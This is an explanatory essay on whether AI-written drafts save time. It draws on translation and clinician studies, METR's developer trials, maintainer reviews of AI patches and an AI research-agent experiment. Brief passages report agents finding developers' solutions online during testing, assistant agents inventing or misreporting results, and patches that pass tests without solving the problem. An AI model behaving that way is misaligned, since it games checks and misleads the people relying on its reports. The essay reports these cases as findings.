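| Kept less than 10% of the draft | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| Kept more than 10% of the draft | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Clinicians who began with a draft spent about 20 seconds longer reading than those who began with a blank reply, whether or not they used the draft. Those who kept a useful part of it spent about 14 seconds less writing, so their total time was roughly the same. Those who discarded nearly all of it also spent longer writing, and their total time was 14 seconds longer.

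The differences in total time could all be due to chance. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, so they may have discarded drafts mostly for complicated messages, which would have taken longer anyway. Still, the longer times are what we would expect if a bad draft adds reading time and saves no writing.

Other hospitals have had similarly mixed results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. Where clinicians used the drafts in practice, they edited nearly all the ones they sent, and measured time savings were inconsistent. Many still felt that the drafts reduced their burden, so clinicians' impressions are no more reliable as a measure of time saved than developers' were in METR's trial.

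### Who loses time?

In translation, the clearest slowdowns from post-editing were among individual translators whose group was faster on average. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) found that post-editing raised output per hour by 172% overall, equivalent to 63% less time, but individual results ranged from a 410% gain to a 7% loss. Translators who accepted more of the machine's sentences unchanged gained more, perhaps because the sentences were good or because they didn't check them very carefully.

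In *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019), four professionals translated banking and finance texts with and without machine drafts. Three worked faster with the drafts. The fourth, who seems to have been careful, was 8% slower but produced translations of above-average quality. The paper suggests that machine translation may help less when someone is aiming for the best possible result, but with only one such translator, this is a guess. All four could also use a translation memory, a database of earlier human translations, so even without the machine drafts they weren't working entirely from scratch.

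Merali's translation trial has better evidence on skill. All participants first translated a text without AI, and the analysis used their times to split them into a faster and a slower half. With each tenfold increase in compute, the slower half cut their time by 21%. The faster half cut theirs by 5%, which could be due to chance. This fits the break-even formula, because someone who is quick by hand has a shorter from-scratch time and so less to gain from any draft. The trial doesn't show that drafts slow experts down, and it measures skill only as speed.

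Subject experts and translation experts may also correct different errors. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) had 16 language-technology researchers and four linguists or translators correct French translations of research abstracts. The two groups' results differed, particularly in terminology and fluency. Nobody translated from scratch, so the experiment can't show which group would have been better off without the drafts.

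The audio-description study tested only beginners, who are slow to write from scratch. A professional would presumably save less time with the better drafts and might lose time on the weak ones, but would probably also be quicker to recognize a hopeless draft and delete it.

### When the finished work differs in quality

Editing times can be compared fairly only if everyone's finished work meets the same standard, and nobody enforced that in these studies. The Spanish translators produced more faulty sentences with the worst drafts, physicians wrote longer replies, and the describers who edited weak drafts left out an instruction that most people working from scratch included. For the translators and describers, the recorded times make weak drafts look better than they were.

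In Merali's trial with consultants, analysts and managers, people using the strongest models handed in worse work than those models produced alone. On analysis and writing tasks, people working without AI averaged 3.5 points out of seven, and those with AI averaged 4.3 regardless of how capable their model was. Graders also scored the models' answers without human help. The weaker models averaged between 3.3 and 3.7, so people improved on them, but the strongest averaged between five and six.

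Merali concludes that participants actively degraded the best answers. Another possible explanation is that participants, who wrote their own prompts, may have received worse answers than the researchers did. But if their drafts were already worth five or six points, much of their editing time was wasted, even though they finished sooner than people without AI. Many of them would have earned more in less time by submitting the draft unchanged, because they were paid double for a grade of five or more.

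## Did flawed drafts slow the developers in METR's 2025 trial?

The editing studies couldn't ensure that everyone's finished work was equally good. METR's 2025 trial comes closer, because its developers wrote changes that had to satisfy the reviewers of well-known software projects.

Becker and colleagues report that the 16 developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR paid them $150 an hour. It randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or without AI, and the developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

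When they could use AI, the developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They did most of the work in February and March 2025, so the results apply to models now well over a year old.

Earlier studies of working programmers counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests, and found increases of 14–51%. But a developer with AI may write longer code, or split the same work into more pieces, without getting more done. METR avoided this problem by timing tasks that the developers had to define before they knew whether they could use AI.

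### How large was the slowdown?

The 19% slowdown has a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, which differs from the measured result by almost 40 percentage points.

Outside experts were even further off. METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result and paid them more for accurate answers. On average, the economists predicted a time saving of 39%. The machine-learning specialists predicted 38%, and none of them predicted a slowdown.

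A simple comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown, 34%, partly because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. The developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Chance could easily produce this difference, but it still makes AI look worse than it was. Becker and colleagues therefore used a regression that adjusts for the developers' forecasts.

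Harder tasks explain only part of the gap between 34% and 19%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reproduced METR's result from the trial's public data and calculated the slowdown in four ways.

| What is compared | Adjusted for forecasts | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Typical percentage change per task | +19% | +23% |
| Total hours | +24% | +34% |

Adjusting for the forecasts reduces the increase in total hours from 34% to 24%. The rest of the gap between this figure and METR's regression estimate comes from how the two methods average the tasks. The regression gives a ten-minute task that doubles in length the same weight as a four-hour task that doubles, while total hours depend more on the long tasks. Working times were more spread out when AI was allowed, so the total rose by more than the typical task did. A manager who wants to know how many hours AI added would probably prefer the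 24% figure.

If most drafts delayed developers by a few minutes and some by hours, we would expect task times to vary more with AI. One participant, the sole active maintainer of jsdom, which imitates a web browser in JavaScript, had two tasks with AI that ran hours over his estimates. Finding out why some tests ran slowly took over four hours instead of 30 minutes, and writing tests for a batch of known bugs took over four hours instead of one. But he also misjudged tasks that he did by hand, and he doesn't think a few unlucky assignments explain the trial's result. Becker and colleagues found longer times with AI at almost every point in the distribution, so a few very slow tasks can't be the whole explanation.

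Developers did each task only once, so the trial can't show how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

### Do the costs of the drafts add up?

METR's staff watched recordings of the developers' screens and labelled each activity to within about ten seconds. In 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

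Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI. At the trial's rates, the developer using AI would spend just under 11 minutes reviewing and cleaning up its output and just under five waiting for it, or about 15 minutes in total. That is close to the 19 extra minutes, but review and waiting didn't necessarily cause most of the slowdown, because AI also reduced the share of time developers spent writing code and looking things up, while writing prompts and sitting idle added time.

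With AI, a task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119. Checking the drafts took 15 of those minutes, which left about 104 for everything else, including writing prompts. To break even, the drafts would have had to cut that other work to 85 minutes, but it took at least as long as the whole task would have taken without AI. Checking took 15% of the from-scratch time, compared with 27% for review in GDPval.

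This calculation is rough because it applies shares from 44 recordings to a slowdown measured on all 246 tasks, and the slowdown on the recorded tasks may have been different. The labels may also understate the time lost to bad drafts. If a developer spends half an hour tracing a bug that AI introduced, an observer could reasonably label it as ordinary debugging.

The developers rejected more than half of what Cursor produced, and other evidence also suggests that the drafts often needed work. All the developers said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three-quarters said they read every line. One described a large restructuring in which AI made odd changes elsewhere in the code that "cost me time to find and remove". He felt it had introduced as many errors as it fixed.

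The jsdom maintainer had similar trouble with repetitive work. He asked an agent to write many similar tests, and neighboring folders contained plenty of examples. The agent still left out links to the bug reports, repeated titles unnecessarily, and tested made-up situations instead of the ones users had reported. He refined his prompt until it produced three or four good tests in a row, but then the output went wrong again and he had to start a new session. In another task, a model kept adding a constant that doesn't exist in the web standard he was implementing.

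He thinks the stylistic faults wouldn't matter much in a small or throwaway project, where he could accept the model's style, but he had to correct them in a codebase of a million lines. Whether a draft is good enough can therefore depend on the project, which is one reason to be careful about applying METR's result elsewhere.

The developers may also have missed some faults. They spent a few extra minutes on changes after review, which would account for roughly a quarter of the time lost on a 100-minute task. But this difference could be due to chance, since Lijo puts its interval at −0.6 to 12.1 minutes.

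Some of the lost time had causes other than flaws in the drafts. Developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when AI was allowed, and one said he went on Twitter while he waited. Another participant, who works on the code of an online forum, recalled that he used to open social media while a prompt was running and stay there long after it had finished, though he did this much less during the trial. Developers would lose time this way even if the drafts were perfect, because they have to wait for each draft and may not come back promptly.

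METR randomized whether developers could use AI but didn't vary the quality of the drafts, so the trial doesn't show how much faster the developers would have been with better ones. The evidence still makes it likely that flawed drafts caused a large part of the slowdown, because drafts that needed little correction should have replaced much more of the developers' own work.

### Why were these developers hard to help?

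Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the low reliability of AI output. The others were that the developers knew their projects well, that the projects were large and complex, that much of the necessary knowledge wasn't written down, and that the developers expected too much of AI.

A developer who knows the code can do the task faster by hand, so drafts have to succeed more often to be worth requesting. Suppose that prompting and waiting take 10 minutes and review takes 20. A newcomer who needs 120 minutes to do the task by hand breaks even when a quarter of his drafts succeed. An expert who needs only 60 minutes breaks even when half of them do. The expert can probably review drafts faster, but he waits just as long for the model. Even if he halves his review time to 10 minutes, a third of the drafts have to succeed.

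The developers had rated their experience with each type of task on a five-point scale, and the slowdown was larger where they rated it highly. It was also larger where they needed less documentation or other reference material. One developer said of a specialized part of the code he maintained that there was "no way agent mode can do better than me". Developers were more positive about AI on unfamiliar work, and one thought it had saved him three hours on Git hooks.

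Unwritten knowledge puts AI at a further disadvantage. One developer said that AI behaved like a new contributor to the project and put its edits in the wrong places. Another knew that an odd-looking line had to stay so that the program would keep working with older versions. The model didn't have this information, and he found it hard to explain everything of that kind in a prompt. Years of experience make an expert faster by hand, so AI drafts have to succeed more often to save him time. But they succeed less often because the model lacks the unwritten knowledge he has gained.

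The developers seem to have overestimated how often a draft would be worth requesting, but they also seem to have stayed careful about what they submitted. In Lijo's mathematical model of review, someone who trusts AI too much checks less, finishes sooner and lets more errors through. METR's developers finished later, and most of them read every line.

The developers still predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer than others. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. If that pattern is real, they might have avoided the slowdown by using AI only where they expected it to save a lot of time.

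Becker and colleagues present these findings about particular groups of tasks as speculative and warn that the trial was too small to support so many comparisons. They collected ratings of experience for only the second half of the tasks. The explanations are also hard to separate, because nearly everyone in the trial was an expert working on a large, old project with many unwritten rules.

### How well does the result stand up to objections?

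Whether 16 developers are too few depends partly on the question. The 246 randomized tasks provide a reasonable amount of evidence about how AI affected these developers' work, but 16 people are a small sample for predicting how it would affect similar developers. Lijo used a method designed for small groups and got an interval from −0.2% to +42%, which just includes no effect.

Lijo also estimates that the trial could reliably detect an effect of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks. The size of the slowdown is therefore very uncertain, but both intervals rule out anything like the 20% time saving that the developers thought they had made.

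Results for individual developers are much less certain. About three-quarters of the participants appear to have been slower with AI. The participant who works on the forum later learned that his own interval ran from 200% slower to 40% faster, which is almost no evidence about whether he was wrong to remember being faster.

Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways to see whether some feature of the trial had produced the slowdown.

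| Version of the analysis | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Main result | 19% |
| Without 25 early tasks randomized by another method | 20% |
| Only developers who met all their task commitments | 21% |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Screen-recording time in place of reported time | 25% |

The last figure covers only tasks with recordings, and the developers' own reports gave a slowdown of 24% for those same tasks. These checks make it unlikely that unfamiliar software or bad timekeeping explains the result. About 12% of tasks were still unreviewed when the study ended, so Becker and colleagues had to estimate their post-review time. When they assumed that each of these tasks needed an extra hour without AI and none with it, the slowdown was still 14%.

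Hourly pay gave the developers little reason to hurry, but it probably doesn't explain why tasks took longer with AI, because the rate was the same for all tasks. METR decided against bonuses for finished tasks because developers might have lowered their standards or divided the work into smaller pieces.

#### Did they know how to use the tools?

Almost all the developers had used tools such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before. METR gave them basic training and occasional advice during the trial. Developers with earlier Cursor experience were slowed about as much as those without it, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference to the slowdown.

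Developers showed no clear improvement during their first 50 hours of using Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI. His result could mean that the tool takes a long time to master, or he could be unusual. Becker and colleagues also suggest that someone who relies on AI for long enough may become slower without it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

The jsdom maintainer had little experience with agents because his employer doesn't allow most outside AI tools, but he doubts this mattered much because he found Cursor's agent easy to learn. Other participants knew AI well. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, Burckhardt describes himself as an early adopter who had access to OpenAI's technology in 2020. He introduces his reflections on the trial with the question "Feeling fast, but working slow?"

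However, the developers may not have been using AI in the best way. Cursor usually generated only a few thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. METR didn't test methods that use more tokens, such as generating many solutions and having another model choose the best. The jsdom maintainer thinks it would have been better to write detailed instructions for all nine of his AI tasks, run the tasks at the same time and review one while the others were in progress. The trial measured people working on a task together with AI, so its result may not apply to delegating several tasks at once.

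#### Did the experiment change how they worked?

Several developers said that being in a study sometimes led them to use AI when it wasn't productive. METR asked developers whether they had used it normally, experimented with it or used it as much as possible. Becker and colleagues concluded that slowdown didn't clearly differ between these groups, although they report in one caption that developers who experimented or used AI as much as possible lost more time. Overuse may therefore have contributed to the slowdown, but developers who used AI normally were slower too.

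Too little use of AI is a less plausible explanation for the slowdown. Developers used no AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, and used it in three of 54 recordings where it wasn't. Both would shrink the measured effect, whether AI was helping or hurting.

The developers may also have worked unusually hard without AI because they wanted to beat it. The blog Second Thoughts points out that this enthusiasm should have worn off over an average of about 15 tasks each, and that the results don't show such a decline. Because the developers could choose the order of their tasks, they might have done the AI ones when they were tired. Becker and colleagues received no reports of this but can't rule it out.

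Some developers may have done more work because AI made it easier, but this probably isn't the main explanation for the slowdown. Developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than those who said it hadn't. Still, one developer said he made tedious changes he might not have bothered with otherwise. Developers also wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, though that difference could be due to chance. If the extra code was useful, the added time wasn't entirely wasted.

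#### Were these the right tasks?

METR asked the developers to break their work into tasks of no more than two hours if they could. One developer said his tasks were normal but came "from the small end". The trial also left out other parts of the job, such as reviewing code and discussing designs.

The participant who works on the forum held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, because he didn't want to risk having it forbidden. He also left out large, open-ended projects that were harder to define in advance, although he thought AI might have helped more with those. Randomization can't correct for these omissions, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that the developers submitted.

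Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in code that the developer doesn't know, and they don't claim that AI slowed down most programmers. The trial shows that experienced people can lose time with AI on ordinary work without noticing, but not how common that is.

### What did the follow-up find?

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases, including some smaller and newer ones. By then, more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task for a while without supervision.

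The results, which METR (2026) published in February, point towards a speedup. Returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New participants took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include a difference of zero.

The change since the first trial is harder to attribute to chance. The difference between +19% and −18% is a little over two standard errors, by a rough calculation from the published intervals, and would usually count as statistically significant. But the calculation treats the two estimates as independent and compares all 16 original developers with the ten who came back.

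If the returning developers did become faster with AI, better drafts are an obvious possible reason, but the developers may also have become better at using AI or chosen different tasks. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Familiarity with the code can't explain the change, because the developers already knew their projects well in the first trial.

METR considers the data unreliable mainly because developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

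An experiment can miss a large saving if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All eleven take 40 hours by hand and 22 with AI, a saving of 45%. If he submits only the first ten, the experiment will show no saving.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the tasks that were taking longest, working without AI would look faster than it was. METR had reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do work they disliked.

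For these reasons, METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. This reasoning depends on developers being able to recognize the tasks where AI would help most. The first trial gives some evidence that they can, because the slowdown was smallest on tasks where they expected AI to save the most time. But the same developers greatly overestimated how much time AI would save, so their reluctance to work without it can't show how much larger the true speedup was.

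Other problems affect the measurements. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and some found it hard to say how much time they had spent on each task. Some also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, including how much documentation and how many tests they wrote. It isn't clear whether correcting for these differences would make AI look better or worse.

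METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that newer models cause "material acceleration". The estimates alone don't support a conclusion that strong. It also depends on METR's view of which tasks and developers are missing from the data, and on what participants told its researchers.

### Can developers now say how much time they save?

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to two times as much with AI, depending on how METR phrased the question.

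METR had expected the figure for speed to be higher. AI can make it easy to build something a person would never have bothered to make by hand, such as an interactive display of research data. He has saved days compared with making it by hand, but the result may be worth very little to his project.

The respondents also estimated that AI had already increased the value of their work by 1.3 times in March 2025. In the same month, METR's developers were doing tasks that took longer with AI. The two groups had different jobs, and value isn't the same as speed, so both results could be right. But the developers in the trial also believed they were benefiting from AI.

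METR doubts the largest claims. It examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more in at least two answers. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and it concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

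Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time. If the respondents overestimated their savings by 40 percentage points, as the developers did in 2025, they would still be saving about a quarter of their time. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, and many respondents did different kinds of work from the developers, so this only suggests that the reported gains could be greatly exaggerated and still reflect a real saving.

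METR has also tried to estimate time savings without asking people or making them work without AI. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model reads records of agents at work and estimates how long a person would have needed for the same work. In a test with only 34 examples, its estimates were on average within a factor of two or three of those made by people. That is much too imprecise to detect a 19% slowdown on a two-hour task, though it may be accurate enough to show that an agent has done a week's work in an afternoon.

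## How much work is left in a draft that mostly works?

METR's trial measured how long developers took with AI, but not how close the AI's drafts were to being finished. METR's August 2025 *Research Update* examines this. The researchers took 18 tasks from two projects in the trial and had an AI agent attempt each one on its own. Fifteen tasks came from stdlib, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours.

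The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial. METR checked the agent's code with tests the developers had written for their own solutions, which were kept hidden from the agent. The code passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR left out several attempts in which the agent found the developer's finished solution online.

The researchers then read one pull request for each of 15 tasks, including four that had passed the tests and 11 that had failed. None was mergeable, meaning good enough for a project's maintainers to accept as it stood. The table shows how many had each of five problems.

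| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every pull request had at least three of these problems, and a fifth of the pull requests had all five. Apart from errors in the core function, the problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, although only four examples passed, which is too few to conclude much. Many of the problems would be easy to fix individually, but the maintainers won't merge a change until all of them are fixed, so the repair time adds up.

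One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several units. The agent's function passed all 26 tests, and METR judged that it did the same job as the developer's. But it was longer than necessary, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and counted characters with new code although the library already had a function for that. The pull request also lacked adequate tests and documentation and broke the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that the fixes would take 15 minutes, the lowest estimate for any draft that passed.

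### The repair estimates

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make each of the 15 pull requests mergeable. The four that passed the tests needed 26 minutes on average, which means the other 11 needed about 48.

The original developers took an average of 78 minutes, so a draft that needs 42 minutes of repair saves time only if prompting, waiting, reading and working out what is wrong take less than 36 minutes in total. For a draft that passes the tests, that limit rises to 52 minutes. The higher limit assumes that the four tasks with passing drafts also took an average of 78 minutes by hand, but they may have been shorter.

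Thirty-six minutes looks like enough time to prompt the AI, wait for the draft, review it and diagnose its problems. GDPval's graders needed 27% of the from-scratch time to review a piece of work. At that rate, review would take 21 minutes here and leave 15 for the other steps, so the average draft would save a little time. But METR's developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, so the repair estimates probably leave something out.

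The most important omission from METR's estimates is probably the time it takes to find a draft's faults. The researchers compared each draft with the developer's finished solution, so they could see what the agent had left out. A developer who receives such a draft has no finished solution to compare it with.

In one task from Hypothesis, a tool that generates example data of a given type, a user had asked for support for type aliases, which let programmers give a type a second name. The agent's code handled ordinary aliases correctly but ignored any custom rule a user had registered for generating an alias's data. The developer's version had a few extra lines to handle these rules, so anyone comparing the two would notice the difference at once. The user's request didn't mention custom rules, so a developer with only the draft would have to think of them himself.

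METR estimated that the repair would take 20 minutes. If the developer needed another 20 minutes to find the fault, the draft would still save time on a 78-minute task as long as prompting, waiting and the rest of the review took less than 38 minutes. If he didn't find it, the fault would count as a missed error.

METR calls its estimates very rough and subjective. The people who made them hadn't written the original solutions, and a developer who knows the project well might fix the same faults faster. The from-scratch times are also uncertain because they come from METR's trial, and some may be for tasks in which the developer could use AI. If AI slowed those tasks down, the 78-minute figure is slightly too high and the true allowance is less than 36 minutes.

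METR also chose two large projects with strict rules, because they were in its trial and had good tests. In a project with looser standards, a developer could use the emoji function immediately. The agent's setup was also simple, and METR thinks project-specific instructions with good examples might have prevented some of the faults.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

METR's own staff judged those 15 pull requests, which all came from one model. METR (2026) addressed both limitations in a larger study published in March. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The benchmark counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 pull requests from five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They could accept each one or request changes.

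METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers who had written what. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time scores 50%.

After this adjustment, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, they would reject between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026). METR's average scores imply a rejection rate of about 60% before the adjustment and a little over 40% after it. The adjusted rate is more useful for deciding whether to ask for a draft, because maintainers might reject their own work too.

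A request for changes could mean five minutes of work or a complete rewrite, so METR also asked the maintainers how far along each patch was towards being mergeable. They rated 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way there. For AI patches that passed the tests, METR's averages imply a share of nearly 60%. The maintainers accepted only about 40% of these AI patches, so they must have sent back roughly 20% that were at least 80% of the way there. The remaining 40% or so were further from mergeable.

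These percentages don't convert directly into minutes, because the last fifth of a job may take much more or less than a fifth of the time. The maintainers also recorded how long they spent on each review and how long they would need to write the change themselves. Those answers would allow a direct estimate of break-even, but they aren't in METR's post.

#### Why the maintainers wanted changes

Many of the patches solved the problem with code that was too long or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere or failed to solve the problem, even though they passed the tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that these basic errors accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections.

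The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, the only fault in Opus 4's solutions was poor code quality. A developer using Opus 4 may therefore have had much less work left than one using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, despite the similar acceptance rates. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

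Simon Ritter of Azul, a Java company, told LeadDev that good and bad style come down to the maintainer's opinion. Comparing the AI drafts with human patches partly corrects for this, since the maintainers' tastes affected those as well. A developer still has to satisfy the maintainer to get a change merged, and the rewriting takes just as long if the objection is a matter of taste.

#### The agents had only one attempt

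METR's agents couldn't revise their pull requests in response to comments, as human developers normally do. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. An agent might deal with a maintainer's comments in a few minutes, but someone would still have to write the comments and check the new version. The study doesn't measure how long that takes.

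Other features of the study could have made the AI patches look better or worse than they were. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, a problem in 14 of the 15 pull requests in the August study. The changes were also much smaller, so less could go wrong. The human solutions averaged 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in August.

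METR also estimated the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. For Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing tests and about eight minutes when it meant satisfying maintainers. Both figures are unstable because the benchmark contains few long tasks.

The study included no model newer than Sonnet 4.5. Joel Becker, a co-author, argues that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months, The Decoder reports. At that pace, going from eight minutes to 50 would take eight to 16 months. That estimate assumes that models get better at writing mergeable code as fast as they get better at passing tests. METR found weak signs that they improve more slowly at writing mergeable code, but the difference disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available at release.

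### When the draft is a research paper

Open-ended research has no set of tests that a draft can pass, and it takes much longer than fixing a bug. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, and separate credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

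One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is losing accuracy because the data have changed. On a scale from one to six, the personality paper scored two and the detector paper scored one, both of which mean rejection.

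The agents nevertheless did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. The researchers fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a rewrite because the first versions were so hard to understand, but they didn't correct the science.

#### What could a researcher reuse?

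The agents' literature reviews impressed both groups of authors, although the final papers cited far fewer works than the originals (16 versus 52, and 36 versus 69). The agents' first ideas also resembled the authors' first ideas. The code was badly organized, but it included a script that reproduced every result.

The results also seem to be reported honestly. Assistant agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, gave it the lowest possible grade but praised how thoroughly it described its limitations. Honest reporting makes the work easier to reuse, because a researcher doesn't have to start by checking whether the experiments took place.

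The conclusions are harder to reuse. In the personality paper, the agent trained a model to imitate only the style of harmful answers and found that the model didn't start behaving harmfully in general. David Africa, one of the original authors, called this significant because earlier research would suggest the opposite. But he also criticized the small training sets, which he thought largely explained why the agent had failed to produce harmful behaviour. A researcher would have to repeat the experiment with better data before relying on the finding.

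In the detector paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". He knew from his own research, though, that the signals the agent had tried don't work. The paper could have saved a newcomer from trying them again, but only if the newcomer trusted results that the agent's experiments were too weak to establish.

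The agent also proposed its own method, which beat two published ones on artificial data. Nguyen thought the method copied earlier work, and he pointed out that the paper described it in two incompatible ways. On real data it scored 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent had also written its own version of one rival method for the comparison, although the original code was public, so a researcher would have to rerun that comparison.

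#### Would reuse repay the review?

Nobody measured whether these drafts would save time, but the break-even point may be low. Kirgis and colleagues say that reviewing a paper in this depth takes days, while the original authors spent months on their research. If a project takes 60 working days and the review takes three, the draft saves time overall once its reusable parts cut more than 5% of the work. A literature review and a working set of experiments could plausibly save a newcomer that much, even with nearly all of the real research still to do.

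The original authors couldn't benefit because they had already done this work. Starting from such a draft is also risky. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small experiments failed. A researcher who accepted those results might drop an idea that deserved a better test, and could lose far more than three days.

A reliable automatic reviewer would save researchers time on bad drafts. The agents regularly sent their papers to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. A researcher warned this way could skip the paper's argument and look only at the code and literature review. But Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, both bad, so they can't tell whether the AI reviewer would recognize a good one.

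The study has other limitations. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The researchers also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. When they repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent found a more realistic dataset but otherwise had similar problems, and it used up its budget in just over two days.

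### How much help do successful agents need?

Researchers who use agents in their daily work can correct them along the way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI calls this "human steering" but doesn't describe what the researchers did or how long it took. An intervention could be a one-line reminder to use a different file, or it could follow an hour spent finding out why an experiment had failed. If a task takes six hours by hand, a draft that needs an hour of corrections and another hour of review still saves four hours. The figure therefore suggests that many of the successes were partly human work, but not that these drafts lost time.

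The figure covers only interventions in successful tasks, but time lost to steering is more likely to be in the failed ones. If a researcher spends two hours correcting an agent and then has to do the task himself, the figure leaves out those two hours. An automatic classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those whose outcome was unclear.

How much time a researcher loses by intervening also depends on what else they are doing. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for a total of 3.1 working days for every working day of its researchers, and many people had several agents going at once. Running several agents avoids some of the idle waiting in METR's trial, but correcting one may mean interrupting the review of another's work.

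### Failing drafts that save time

A draft that fails its tests can take less time to finish than one that passes. The type-alias draft for Hypothesis failed two tests, and METR estimated it would take 20 minutes to fix. Another draft, a stdlib function that applies an operation to every item in a list, needed an estimated 30 minutes even though METR judged its core function correct. It lacked tests and documentation and had formatting errors. It also skipped empty places in the list, unlike the developer's version. Neither the request nor the tests specified which behaviour was right, so a developer would have to decide.

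Failing a test nearly always means that some work remains. In the March study, maintainers reviewed failed AI patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. But a pass/fail score treats every failing draft as worthless and every passing draft as finished. The table compares those assumptions with METR's repair estimates for the 15 pull requests from August, using 78 minutes as the time to do each task from scratch.

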